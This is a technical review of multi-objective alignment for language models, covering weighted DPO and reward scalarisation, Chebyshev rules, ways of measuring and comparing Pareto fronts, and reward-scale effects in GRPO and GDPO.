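
### Weighting the losses

Minimising a weighted DPO loss, $\sum_i w_i\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$, avoids reward models. Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the DPO loss on objective $i$'s labels. *COS-DPO*, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, builds on this kind of loss, partly to adjust product-search rankings at Amazon, where different teams want different balances between objectives.

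To see how this differs from weighting the rewards, take the full and cautious answers again. The helpfulness label favours the full answer and the harmlessness label favours the cautious one. If $\Delta$ is the shift towards the full answer and $w$ is the weight on helpfulness, the combined loss is

$$-w\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)-(1-w)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)=w$. The sizes of the differences, 1 point and 5 points, have disappeared. With equal weights the two labels cancel and the model stays where it started, even if one answer is slightly more helpful and the other prevents a death.

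Collecting many labels for each objective recovers some of this information, because people will disagree about a 1-point difference but almost never about a 5-point one. But the weighted loss then averages choice probabilities, while the weighted reward averages the underlying scores. A probability can't go above 1, so a very large difference affects the weighted loss little more than a fairly large one. The table shows how much each method multiplies the odds of the full answer over the cautious one when $\beta=1$.

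| Weight on helpfulness | Weighted rewards | Weighted losses, one label each | Weighted losses, many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 4.00 | 1.42 |

In the last row, the two methods move the model in opposite directions.

When a pair has the same label under both objectives, the weights don't affect its loss, because both objectives contribute the same loss and the weights sum to 1. This happens whenever the better of two Reddit summaries is also the shorter one.

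Despite these limits, weighted losses are simple, and one badly miscalibrated reward score can't dominate them. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* found that MODPO consistently produced better fronts than the weighted loss, and attributed this partly to the difficulty of learning from two noisy sets of labels at once. But the comparison measured average reward, which MODPO is designed to maximise and the weighted loss is not, so it favoured MODPO.

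### A compromise that no weights select

Both methods assume that a weighted sum can express the trade-off the developer wants. The standard counterexample has three possible responses to a risky question. A is a full answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, B is a refusal that scores 0 and 1, and C is a guarded, partial answer that scores 0.45 on both. None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front.

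With weight $w$ on helpfulness, A gets a weighted score of $w$, B gets $1-w$ and C gets 0.45. Since $w$ and $1-w$ can't both be below 0.5, at least one of A and B always beats C. No choice of weights will therefore select C, even if the developer thinks it is the best of the three answers.

On a graph with one objective on each axis, C lies below the straight line from A to B, so the front bends inwards there, which makes it *non-convex*. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a paper about which groups benefit most from a treatment, gives the geometric reason why a weighted sum can't select points in such a bend. All outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Choosing the best outcome means moving that line outwards as far as it can go while still touching the front, and the last point of contact is never inside the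 bend. A point is *supported* if some choice of weights selects it, so C is unsupported.

Whether a weighted sum can select C depends on how high C scores. If it scored 0.55 on both objectives, any weight between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

### Chebyshev scalarisation

A different way of turning the objectives into one number is to look at the worst shortfall. Let $z_i$ be the best achievable score on objective $i$ alone, so that $z$ is an *ideal point* that usually no single policy can reach. *Chebyshev scalarisation* (also spelled Tchebycheff) chooses the policy that minimises

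$$\max_i\; w_i\left(z_i-J_i(\pi)\right),$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the policy's average score on objective $i$. Here the ideal point is (1, 1). With equal weights, A and B each have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.5, while C's is $0.5\times0.55=0.275$, so C wins. It keeps winning for any weight on helpfulness between about 0.35 and 0.65.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that this rule can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whatever the shape of the front. Its weakness is that it depends only on the worst shortfall. If a fourth answer, D, scored 0.45 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, it would dominate C, but the two would tie under equal weights. When policies tie like this, some may be only weakly Pareto optimal.

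A smooth version reduces this problem and is easier to train with, since the maximum has sharp corners that gradient methods handle badly. As *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) writes it, the quantity to maximise is

$$-\mu\log\sum_i\exp\left(\frac{w_i(z_i-J_i)}{\mu}\right).$$

When $\mu$ is close to 0, only the worst shortfall matters. As $\mu$ grows, the other shortfalls matter more, and the rule approaches the plain weighted sum. In the example with equal weights, the rule selects C when $\mu$ is below about 1.24 and ranks A and B above C when $\mu$ is larger.

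Experiments outside language modelling give Chebyshev rules some support. On *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take the weights as an input, the smooth Chebyshev rule was the most robust of the rules tested on highly non-convex fronts, as measured by hypervolume. The researchers had to keep estimating the ideal point during training because its true value was unknown. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared the ordinary Chebyshev rule with weighted sums in small reinforcement-learning problems. Each did better in one of the two experiments, and many different weights produced duplicate solutions.

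The choice of rule also matters less when the objectives barely conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used a Chebyshev rule to improve the software that lets language models act as agents. On one benchmark, a single version ended up best on both objectives, which left no trade-off for a weighted sum to miss. The nearly independent objectives in Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiments may be a similar case.

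### The case for randomising

A strong objection to the A, B and C example is that a language model doesn't have to give the same answer every time. If it gives A and B half the time each, it averages 0.5 on each objective, which dominates C. So once random choices are allowed, C is no longer on the front, and excluding it, as the weighted sum does, is correct.

A policy's average score is the sum of each response's score times its probability, so mixing two policies mixes their average scores in the same proportions. Every point on a straight line between two achievable outcomes is therefore achievable too, and the Pareto front can't curve inward. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved the harder case, where an agent takes a long series of actions and chooses each one at random with probabilities that depend only on its current situation. Researchers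 had believed for over a decade that the outcomes of such policies formed irregular shapes, which was a main reason for distrusting weighted sums. Qiu and colleagues confirmed that weighted sums find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies can be random, but can miss some if policies have to be deterministic.

Even when a weighted sum can find every policy, it may not let us choose a particular one. In the example, equal weights make A, B and every mixture of the two tie at 0.5, while a weight of 0.51 on helpfulness makes the model answer A every time. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to a corner of the front, and the few others leave the choice along a whole edge to chance. Chebyshev scalarisation avoids this problem because it can give each mixture on such an edge its own weights, as Qiu and colleagues show.

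Lu and colleagues added a bonus for randomness so that each set of weights has one best outcome, which changes gradually as the weights change. The bonus can be the entropy of the policy's choices, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. But too large a bonus distorts the original problem. When Lu and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot, the largest of the four bonuses they tried reduced its final performance.

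In multi-objective RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the reference model already has the same mathematical effect. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equally often and $\beta=0.1$. With equal weights, the best policy gives A and B 38% of the time each and C 23%. Raising the weight on helpfulness to 0.6 increases A's share to 74% rather than 100%.

A weighted sum of rewards misses very few trade-offs if the model can represent any probability distribution and the developer cares only about average scores.

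### What an average hides

Average scores often summarize safety poorly. If 10,000 people ask the risky question, the model that flips a coin gives about 5,000 the full, dangerous answer and refuses the rest. The model that always responds with C gives nobody the dangerous answer. The coin-flipping model has better averages on both objectives, but hardly any developer would release it.

Switching to Chebyshev scalarisation helps if the developer applies the rule to each response before averaging. Applying it to the averages doesn't solve the problem, because the coin flip has an average shortfall of 0.5 on each objective, or 0.25 after weighting, which is better than C's 0.275. The following table uses equal weights. Higher is better for the weighted sum, and lower is better in the two Chebyshev columns.

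| Policy | Average scores | Weighted sum | Chebyshev on the averages | Chebyshev on each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always B | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always C | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| A or B by coin flip | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the last column, the coin flip is no better than A or B alone, because each answer still fails completely on one objective. A weighted sum can't distinguish between balancing the objectives within each answer and balancing them only on average, because it gives the same result whether the developer applies it to individual answers or to average scores.

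This scoring method is easy to combine with RLHF. The reward for each response becomes the negative of its largest weighted shortfall. With the same reference model and $\beta=0.1$, C's share of the answers rises from 23% to 83%. The method is a non-linear rule like those Vamplew and colleagues proposed. A developer could also require every response to meet a minimum level of harmlessness.

Averages can also make published Pareto fronts hard to interpret. A point halfway along a plot of average helpfulness and harmlessness could come from a model that writes careful, partly helpful answers, or from one that refuses half the questions and answers the rest recklessly. To tell which, readers need the distribution of scores across individual responses.

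### What one network can express

The mixing argument also assumes that if two policies are available, every mixture of them is available too. This is true of the set of all possible policies, but a developer trains one network with a fixed design, and that network may not be able to represent the mixtures.

A tiny network might have one adjustable parameter $\theta$ and output A with probability $\sigma(\theta-5)$, B with probability $\sigma(-\theta-5)$, and C otherwise. At $\theta=10$ it almost always outputs A, at $\theta=-10$ it almost always outputs B, and at $\theta=0$ it outputs C about 99% of the time. No value of $\theta$ makes it output A half the time and B the other half. Averaging the parameters of the A version and the B version gives $\theta=0$, so the averaged network almost always outputs C instead of splitting evenly between A and B.

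Raising $\theta$ always increases average helpfulness and lowers average harmlessness, so every setting of this network is Pareto optimal among the policies it can represent. But with equal weights, the weighted sum is lowest at the compromise, $\theta=0$. Training that starts slightly to one side moves away from it, towards always answering or always refusing. Lee and colleagues therefore define supported policies relative to what a network's parameters can express. Training on a weighted sum can find the best of those policies for the given weights, but this does not tell us how many other Pareto-optimal policies no choice of weights would find.

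Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that this happens in small networks that learn several prediction tasks at once, when the tasks share a layer too narrow to serve them all perfectly. The achievable outcomes then form several curved surfaces. No weights can reach the valleys where these surfaces meet, and the most balanced outcomes can lie there. When the researchers trained networks to predict the forces in three robot arms, using 100,000 random sets of weights, the results clustered where the network did well on only one or two arms. Two methods that adjust each training step to suit all the tasks found balanced solutions that the weighted sums missed.

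Hu, Xian and colleagues also showed that choosing at random between two trained networks removes the dents in the trade-off curve. A chatbot that did this would need to store both models, and it would again give dangerous answers half the time.

It's unclear how much of this applies to language models. The proof covers only linear networks with a shared layer that is either one unit wide or one unit too narrow. In the one-unit case, weighted sums reach the whole front if the signs of the tasks' best predictions can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. With two tasks, flipping at most one is always enough, so the failure needs at least three tasks. Most fronts that researchers have drawn for language models have only two objectives. Weighted sums can fail with two objectives in non-linear networks, as the one-parameter example shows, but Hu, Xian and colleagues acknowledge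 that several experimental comparisons found well-tuned weighted sums to be as good as more specialised methods, or better.

The conflict also has a different source. In these small networks, the tasks conflict because they share limited capacity, so a wide enough shared layer lets the network do all of them as well as possible. A larger language model can probably come closer to representing any mixture of answers, but a single answer can't both give dangerous instructions and withhold them, however large the model is.

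## How is a Pareto front measured, and when is one better than another?

A plotted front shows only the best of the policies that researchers tested, so it depends on how they ran the test. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, followed the usual steps when they compared methods for trading off helpfulness and harmlessness:

1. Choose a grid of weights. They used 11 settings, going from all the weight on one objective to all the weight on the other in steps of 0.1.
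2. Obtain a policy for each setting, either by training or combining separate models or by using a steerable model, which takes the weights as an input.
3. Generate responses to prompts kept out of training. They set aside 1,500 of their 10,000 examples for this.
4. Score every response on every objective and average the scores, so that each setting becomes one point on a graph. Two reward models did the scoring.
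5. Drop the points that other points from the same method dominate.
6. Compare what is left with the fronts of other methods.

Adding a point to the grid of weights can push a front outwards but never inwards, so a fair comparison needs the same grid for every method. Chen and colleagues used five settings between 0.2 and 0.8, so their fronts leave out what happens when one objective gets all the weight. Grids are sparser with three objectives, where steps of 0.1 would require 66 settings, but Lin and colleagues used 36 and Lee and colleagues used 13.

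### When one front beats another

One front is clearly better than another if, for every point on the other front, it has a point at least as good on all objectives, and the reverse is not true. This test rarely settles a comparison, because the sets of solutions that different methods find typically don't dominate each other (Li and Yao, 2017, *Dominance Move*).

Suppose that one method, Spread, offers three policies that score (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) on two objectives. Another method, Single, gives (2.5, 2.5) whatever the weights. Single beats Spread's middle policy on both objectives, but Spread's other two policies each score 3 on one objective, which Single can't match. A user who puts less than a quarter or more than three quarters of the weight on the first objective gets a higher weighted score from Spread. Users in between do better with Single. Any overall ranking of the two therefore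 depends on an assumption about which users matter.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume is the most common way to reduce a front to one number. Each point $y_i$ on the front forms a rectangle with a *reference point* $r$ that is worse on every objective, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together (or the volume, with three or more objectives):

$$\mathrm{HV}=\mathrm{Volume}\left(\bigcup_i\,[r,\,y_i]\right).$$

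From the reference point (0, 0), Spread covers three columns of width 1 with heights 3, 2 and 1, for a total area of 6. Single covers a 2.5 by 2.5 square, an area of 6.25, so it ranks first even though its one point offers no choice of trade-off. From (−1, −1), Spread covers an area of 13 and Single covers 12.25, so Spread ranks first.

In this example, moving the reference point to $(-c,-c)$ gives Spread a lead of $c-0.25$. Lowering the reference point adds a strip of area along each axis, and the strip is longer for the method with the higher best score on that objective. A distant reference point therefore favours methods with extreme policies, while a close one favours methods with balanced policies. Li and Yao give a similar example, in which one set of solutions leads another 44 to 40 with one reference point but trails it 48 to 49 with a different one.

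Lee and colleagues set the reference point on each objective by taking the lowest score of any method at any weights and subtracting a tenth of the range of scores. For Spread and Single, this gives (0.8, 0.8), and Single wins by 2.89 to 1.84. Adding a poor third method that scores (−1, −1) moves the reference point to (−1.4, −1.4) and reverses their order, so that Spread beats Single by 16.36 to 15.21.

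*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) gives a version of the rule that calculates the range from only the non-dominated points, so the useless method would not affect it. Under any rule, though, a point outside the region set by the reference point adds nothing to the hypervolume.

Hypervolume is consistent with dominance, as *Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) notes. If one front is better than another in the strict sense above, its hypervolume is at least as high from every reference point. So if the ranking flips between reference points, that is a sign that neither front is better for everyone. Reporting the hypervolume from several reference points would reveal this.

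A high hypervolume doesn't guarantee a varied set of policies either. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) gives an example with two objectives, one of which has almost the same value for every solution. Finding a solution in the best 1% on that objective barely changes the hypervolume, while finding one in the best 1% on the other can multiply it by 10.9. A method can therefore get a high hypervolume by optimising one objective alone.

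Li and Yao propose a measure that needs no reference point. It is the smallest total distance that one method's points would have to move to match or beat every point of the other. Spread would have to move its middle policy from (2, 2) to (2.5, 2.5), a total of 1. Single would have to move to (3, 3), also a total of 1. They tie, which seems right for this example. The measure still depends on the scales of the objectives, because it adds distances on one objective to distances on the other.

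### Measures that use the weights

Hypervolume takes no account of which weights produced which point. A steerable model that became more harmless when the user asked for helpfulness, and the reverse, would have the same hypervolume as one that worked properly. Lee and colleagues therefore report three more measures. Let $J(\pi_w)$ be the average scores of the policy that a method provides for weights $w$, let $s_w=w\cdot J(\pi_w)$ be its weighted score, and let $W$ be the grid. Then

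$$\text{inner product}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w\in W}s_w,$$

$$\text{minimum scalarised return}=\min_{w\in W}s_w,$$

$$\text{preference gap}=\max_{w\in W}s_w-\min_{w\in W}s_w.$$

Higher is better for the first two measures, and lower is better for the gap. The table shows these measures for the example, with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 on the first objective. In "Spread, reversed", the three policies are the same, but each user gets the one meant for the opposite weights.

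| Method | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Inner product | Minimum return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 6 | 13 | 2.67 | 2 | 1 |
| Spread, reversed | 6 | 13 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Single | 6.25 | 12.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The inner product separates the working model from the reversed one. But because it is an average, good results at other weight settings can hide a very bad result at one. It also counts every setting on the grid equally, even if hardly any users want some of them, and gives more influence to objectives whose scores vary more.

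The minimum return shows how the worst-served user fares, but it depends on each reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary because Bradley-Terry training uses only the differences between scores. Adding 2 to every score on the first objective doesn't change the responses, but it raises Spread's minimum return to 3 and leaves Single's at 2.5, which reverses their order.

The preference gap is the weakest of the three measures. Single gets a perfect gap of 0 by ignoring the weights, and the reversed model scores as well as the working one. Lee and colleagues therefore advise reading the gap together with the minimum return and the front itself.

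These measures often rank real models differently. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, GenARM had the second-highest hypervolume of four methods but the lowest inner product, which suggests that it reached good trade-offs but often not the ones specified by the weights. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation test, the steerable model Panacea had the lowest hypervolume of five methods but the highest inner product.

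*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real counterpart to Single, a method that steers a frozen model by choosing among candidate continuations as it generates text. The method had the highest hypervolume of the six tested. But across seven very different weight settings, its quality score stayed between 0.787 and 0.821, its safety score between 0.955 and 0.973, and its honesty score between 0.649 and 0.694. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the even spacing of its points partly reflects these narrow ranges.

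### Scoring with the training reward model

The axes of a Pareto front usually show reward model scores, often from the same models used to train the policies. In that case, training favours any response that the reward model scores too highly, and the inflated scores appear as improvement on the front.

An idealised case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the true quality of the reference model's responses follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, also with variance 1. With $\beta=1$, the best policy for this reward raises the average score by 2 but the true quality by only 1. A held-out scorer whose errors are independent of the reward model's would show a gain of 1. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both learned from similar data, it would show a gain of 1.5. A held-out scorer therefore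 removes from the measured gain only the effect of errors it doesn't share with the reward model.

Lee and colleagues made this kind of check for harmlessness and helpfulness by rescoring every method's responses with reward models not used in training. Their own method, MAESTRO, stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, but the front for another method, Rewards-in-Context, fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning.

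Rewards-in-Context trains a language model to imitate responses whose reward scores appear in the prompt, and a user then steers the model by stating target scores. The method therefore depends closely on the particular reward models that supplied the scores, and Lee and colleagues conclude that it fitted those models rather than the objectives they were meant to measure.

The second set of scores also changed the shape of the HH-RLHF fronts, because it no longer rewarded needless refusals like the one to the yogurt question. Such refusals aren't helpful either, so the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front became worse on both objectives. Under the first set of scores, those models had seemed to trade helpfulness for safety. Because the fault in the first scores affected all the methods, a ranking of methods could still be correct even though the fronts were wrong.

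### Refusals that count as safety

If a safety score depends only on harmful content, a model can get full marks by refusing everything, because a refusal contains nothing harmful. To try to guard against this, Karmakar and colleagues defined safety as 1 minus the average of a toxicity rating and a harmfulness rating, left refusals out of the formula, and reported the refusal rate separately.

Reporting the refusal rate separately made one method look very different. MOD, which blends the next-word probabilities of several models, had the best safety score (0.991), but it refused 66.6% of the prompts and scored only 0.348 for quality. Swiss-Knife had a slightly lower safety score (0.964) but refused only 27.5%.

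Refusals can still raise the safety score even when the formula leaves them out, because they get low ratings for toxicity and harmfulness. Publishing the refusal rate protects against this, and so does the harmonic mean that Karmakar and colleagues use to combine quality $q$, safety $s$ and honesty $h$. This mean, $3/(1/q+1/s+1/h)$, is low whenever any of the three is low. MOD gets 0.474 on this measure, while an ordinary average would give it 0.583.

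A single refusal rate also doesn't distinguish correct refusals from needless ones. The 120 test prompts were split equally between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so a rate of 27.5% could reflect good judgement or a lot of needless refusals. Karmakar and colleagues write that their method answered some prompts it should have deflected, and that evasive answers to harmless prompts may explain part of its lower toxicity. It would be much clearer to report both the share of harmful requests that a model answers and the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

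### Ranking two summaries is not writing one

Some fronts don't score generated text at all. For quality and conciseness, Chen and colleagues kept back 2,000 pairs of existing summaries and measured how strongly each trained model favoured the better one. Their *margin* for quality is

$$m_{\mathrm{qual}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\left(\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right)\right],$$

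where $y^+$ is the summary that people preferred. The margin for conciseness, $m_{\mathrm{conc}}$, has the same form, with the shorter summary as $y^+$. A model that finds both summaries in every pair equally likely scores 0.5.

Chen and colleagues prefer margins for tracking training because they are more deterministic and objective than scores from a judge. Margins do avoid the randomness of sampling and the faults of a judge. But the two margins are tied together by arithmetic. When the better summary is the longer one, the pair adds $\sigma(a)$ to one average and $\sigma(-a)$ to the other, and these always sum to 1. If 60% of the held-out pairs conflict, as in the full dataset, then for any model

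$$m_{\mathrm{qual}}+m_{\mathrm{conc}}=0.6+0.8\,m_{\mathrm{agree}},$$

where $m_{\mathrm{agree}}$ is the average margin on the other 40%, in which the better summary is also the shorter one. The sum of the two margins can rise only if the model improves on the pairs without a conflict. A front that moves outwards on this graph therefore shows that the model has learned to favour summaries that are both better and shorter. It doesn't show that the model has found a good compromise where the objectives disagree.

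Margins are also weak evidence of what a model would write. Suppose a model gives the better summary a probability of $e^{-60}$ and the worse one $e^{-62}$. It scores 0.88 on that pair, but it will almost never produce either one, and the summaries it does produce could be much worse.

Experiments with ordinary DPO suggest this is a practical concern. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter model during training. While the model's parameters stayed close to the reference model's, its accuracy at ranking fixed pairs rose together with the win rate of its own text, but the two were not reliably linked once the parameters moved further away. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a model can reach a lower DPO loss yet have a lower win rate.

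In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), the DPO variant that classified held-out pairs most accurately, by about 8 percentage points, did not have the best overall score. Its extra accuracy came from pairs in which one answer was only slightly better, and it did worse on pairs with a clear winner.

### Old judges for new summaries

Chen and colleagues had each model summarise 2,000 Reddit posts, then scored the summaries for quality with a judge built on GPT-2 and for faithfulness with a detector built on BART. Lee and colleagues used the same two scorers, so any agreement between the two papers could come partly from the scorers' errors.

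GPT-2 and BART are small models from 2019, while the summarisers Chen and colleagues tested are several years newer and have 4 to 8 billion parameters. The GPT-2 judge was trained on the Reddit comparisons of older models' summaries, so it may favour longer summaries, as the labellers did, and misjudge text from newer models. It will also be less reliable at choosing between two good summaries, because people often disagreed about which summary was better.

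The faithfulness scale has a different problem. Lee and colleagues use the detector's raw output for the "faithful" class, which has no upper limit, although a summary can't be more faithful than one with no unsupported claims. If we read this output as log-odds, an increase from 2 to 4 means the detector's confidence has risen from 88% to 98%. The summary may have had no unsupported claims at either score, so the front can move outwards without the model making fewer mistakes.

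The choice of judge can also determine whether a front appears. For example, MAESTRO's summaries collapsed to a single point after Lee and colleagues changed the quality scorer. Stronger judges are easy to find. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to compare answers in their safety experiments, but not to compare summaries.

A stronger judge still needs checking, and human comparisons at a few points along a front would take little work. Karmakar and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge text from smaller Qwen models, and they list their reliance on one family of judges as a limitation. Judges of this type also vary more between passes when rating quality than when rating safety.

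### Seeds and error bars

Training a model again with a different random seed produces a somewhat different front. Watanabe points out that papers often plot a front without showing this variation, and recommends the *empirical attainment surface*. For each possible outcome $y$, it uses the share of $S$ runs whose front $F_s$ has a point at least as good as $y$ on every objective:

$$\alpha(y)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}\left[F_s\text{ matches or beats }y\right].$$

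With five runs, a typical front is the boundary of the outcomes that at least three of the runs reached, and a band around it can show how much the runs differ. Error bars on the hypervolume are a poor substitute because they can be extremely small for some distributions of scores, as Watanabe shows.

Lee and colleagues trained with five seeds, so readers can tell which of their results are reliable. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness was 10.59, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The next-best method, Bone Soups, had 9.48, with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. On summarisation, MAESTRO led by 1.478 to 1.470, but its standard deviation was 0.111, so this is effectively a tie. Lin and colleagues give a single value for each method, so the variation between runs is unknown.

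Karmakar and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling their results 10,000 times. This captures variation from the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. Their 840 responses came from 120 prompts, each used once with each of seven settings of the weights. Responses to the same prompt are likely to get similar scores, so treating all 840 as independent would make the error bars too narrow.

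Noise can create an apparent Pareto front where there is none. Suppose a researcher tests a model at 11 settings of the weights, but the model ignores them. Its average scores will still vary by chance. If the variation on the two objectives is independent, the expected number of points that no other point dominates is $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{11}$, or about 3, and the researcher could mistake these points for real trade-offs.

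Testing a model that can't respond to the weights is a good way to measure this noise. Karmakar and colleagues tested one, and its combined score varied by 0.030 across the seven settings, compared with 0.028 for Swiss-Knife.

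## Why can the trade-off a user gets differ from the weights the user set?

A user who gives harmlessness and helpfulness equal weights can end up with a model that is much safer but less helpful than before. A weight only multiplies a score, so its effect depends on how much the score varies, when training applies the weight, and the shape of the Pareto front. The *effective weights* are the weights that training applied, expressed with all the objectives on a common scale.

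### Different scales

Training responds to differences between responses, so a reward with widely varying scores has more influence than one whose scores hardly vary. Let $\sigma_i$ be the standard deviation of the scores on objective $i$, and let $z_i$ be the number of standard deviations by which a response beats the average. The response's weighted reward then exceeds the average by $\sum_i w_i\sigma_i z_i$, which makes the effective weights

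$$\tilde w_i=\frac{w_i\sigma_i}{\sum_j w_j\sigma_j}.$$

Suppose harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 4 and quality scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the user weights both at 0.5, the effective weights are 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for quality. To get equal effective weights, the user would have to set the harmlessness weight to 0.2 and the quality weight to 0.8.

If the objectives conflict, unequal scales can make one of them worse. The earlier bell-curve example shows this with $\beta=1$ and the correlation of −0.65 that Lee and colleagues measured between harmlessness and helpfulness. When both scores have the same spread, equal weights improve each objective by 0.18 standard deviations. When harmlessness scores have four times the spread of helpfulness scores, equal weights improve harmlessness by 1.68 standard deviations but lower helpfulness by 0.80. Helpfulness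 then improves only if it has more than 72% of the weight.

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with three actions: one that is best for the first objective, one that is best for the second, and a compromise. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, training settled on the action that was best for the second objective, as it should. When every reward for the first objective was multiplied by 20 and the weights were left unchanged, training favoured the action that was best for the first objective. On the original reward scale, the effective weights had become 0.69 and 0.31.

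The simplest remedy is to divide each reward by its standard deviation among responses to the same prompt, since those are the responses that training compares. A standard deviation measured once before training can go out of date, because the spread changes as the model learns. For example, once a model refuses nearly every dangerous request, its harmlessness scores barely vary, and the effective weight on harmlessness falls.

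Abdolmaleki and colleagues replaced the weights with budgets. Each objective gets a limit $\epsilon_i$ on how far it may move the policy in one step, measured by KL divergence. The method first finds the best policy for each objective within its budget,

$$q_i(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{Q_i(x,y)}{\eta_i}\right),$$

where $Q_i$ is the expected reward and $\eta_i$ is set so that the move stays within the budget. It then trains one policy to fit all the $q_i$ together. Multiplying a reward by 20 also multiplies its $\eta_i$ by 20, so the change cancels, and in the three-action test the policies stayed the same.

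The budgets also helped in a harder task, in which a simulated humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. Their hypervolume was 18% higher than that of weighted sums, and 2.7 times as high when Abdolmaleki and colleagues made the energy penalty ten times as large. But weighted sums had the higher hypervolume on a motion-copying task with five mostly compatible objectives.

### Adding the rewards too early

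Many developers now train language models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). It samples several responses to each prompt and gives each one an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and then normalise the total.

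This normalisation doesn't correct the scale problem. Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSlider*, a paper on image and video models, showed why by rewriting the advantage as

$$A=\frac{\sum_i w_i(r_i-\mu_i)}{\sigma_{\mathrm{total}}}=\sum_i\frac{w_i\sigma_i}{\sigma_{\mathrm{total}}}\,z_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the group's average on objective $i$. Dividing by $\sigma_{\mathrm{total}}$ shrinks or stretches every objective's contribution by the same factor, so the ratio between two objectives is still $w_i\sigma_i$ to $w_j\sigma_j$.

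Adding the rewards before normalising them also hides how many objectives a response satisfies. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed normalising each reward separately within the group, then taking the weighted sum of the results and rescaling it across the whole training batch. The table compares the two methods before that rescaling, for two responses and two equally weighted pass-or-fail rewards.

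| Response 1 passes | Response 2 passes | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither test | One test | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Neither test | Both tests | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| One test | Both tests | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Only the first test | Only the second test | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO gives the same signal in the first three rows, although the second response is much further ahead in the second row. GDPO gives that row twice the signal.

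With equal weights, neither GRPO nor GDPO gives a training signal for three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. The second set of scores is the mirror image of the first, so the two still cancel after GDPO normalises them. Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO gives a signal in this case, which is wrong.

In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) applied GDPO to image captions, with continuous rewards for correctness, coverage and fluency. They proved that GRPO can't distinguish two captions with the same total reward, even if their individual rewards differ. GDPO similarly can't distinguish responses in a group whose normalised rewards have the same total. In effect, GDPO is GRPO with the weights recalculated for each prompt, plus a stronger signal when the objectives agree.

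The measured gains are real but uneven:

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
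| Apps coding problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| | Code with bugs | 20.3% | 18.8% |

Before training, the two maths models scored 29.8% and 55.4% on AIME, but most of their answers were over the length limit. GDPO shortened the answers with a smaller loss of accuracy, but did not make the models better at these problems. The tool-calling comparison mixes two effects. Correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 and format scores from 0 to 1, so normalising them separately changed the effective weights as well as the strength of the signal.

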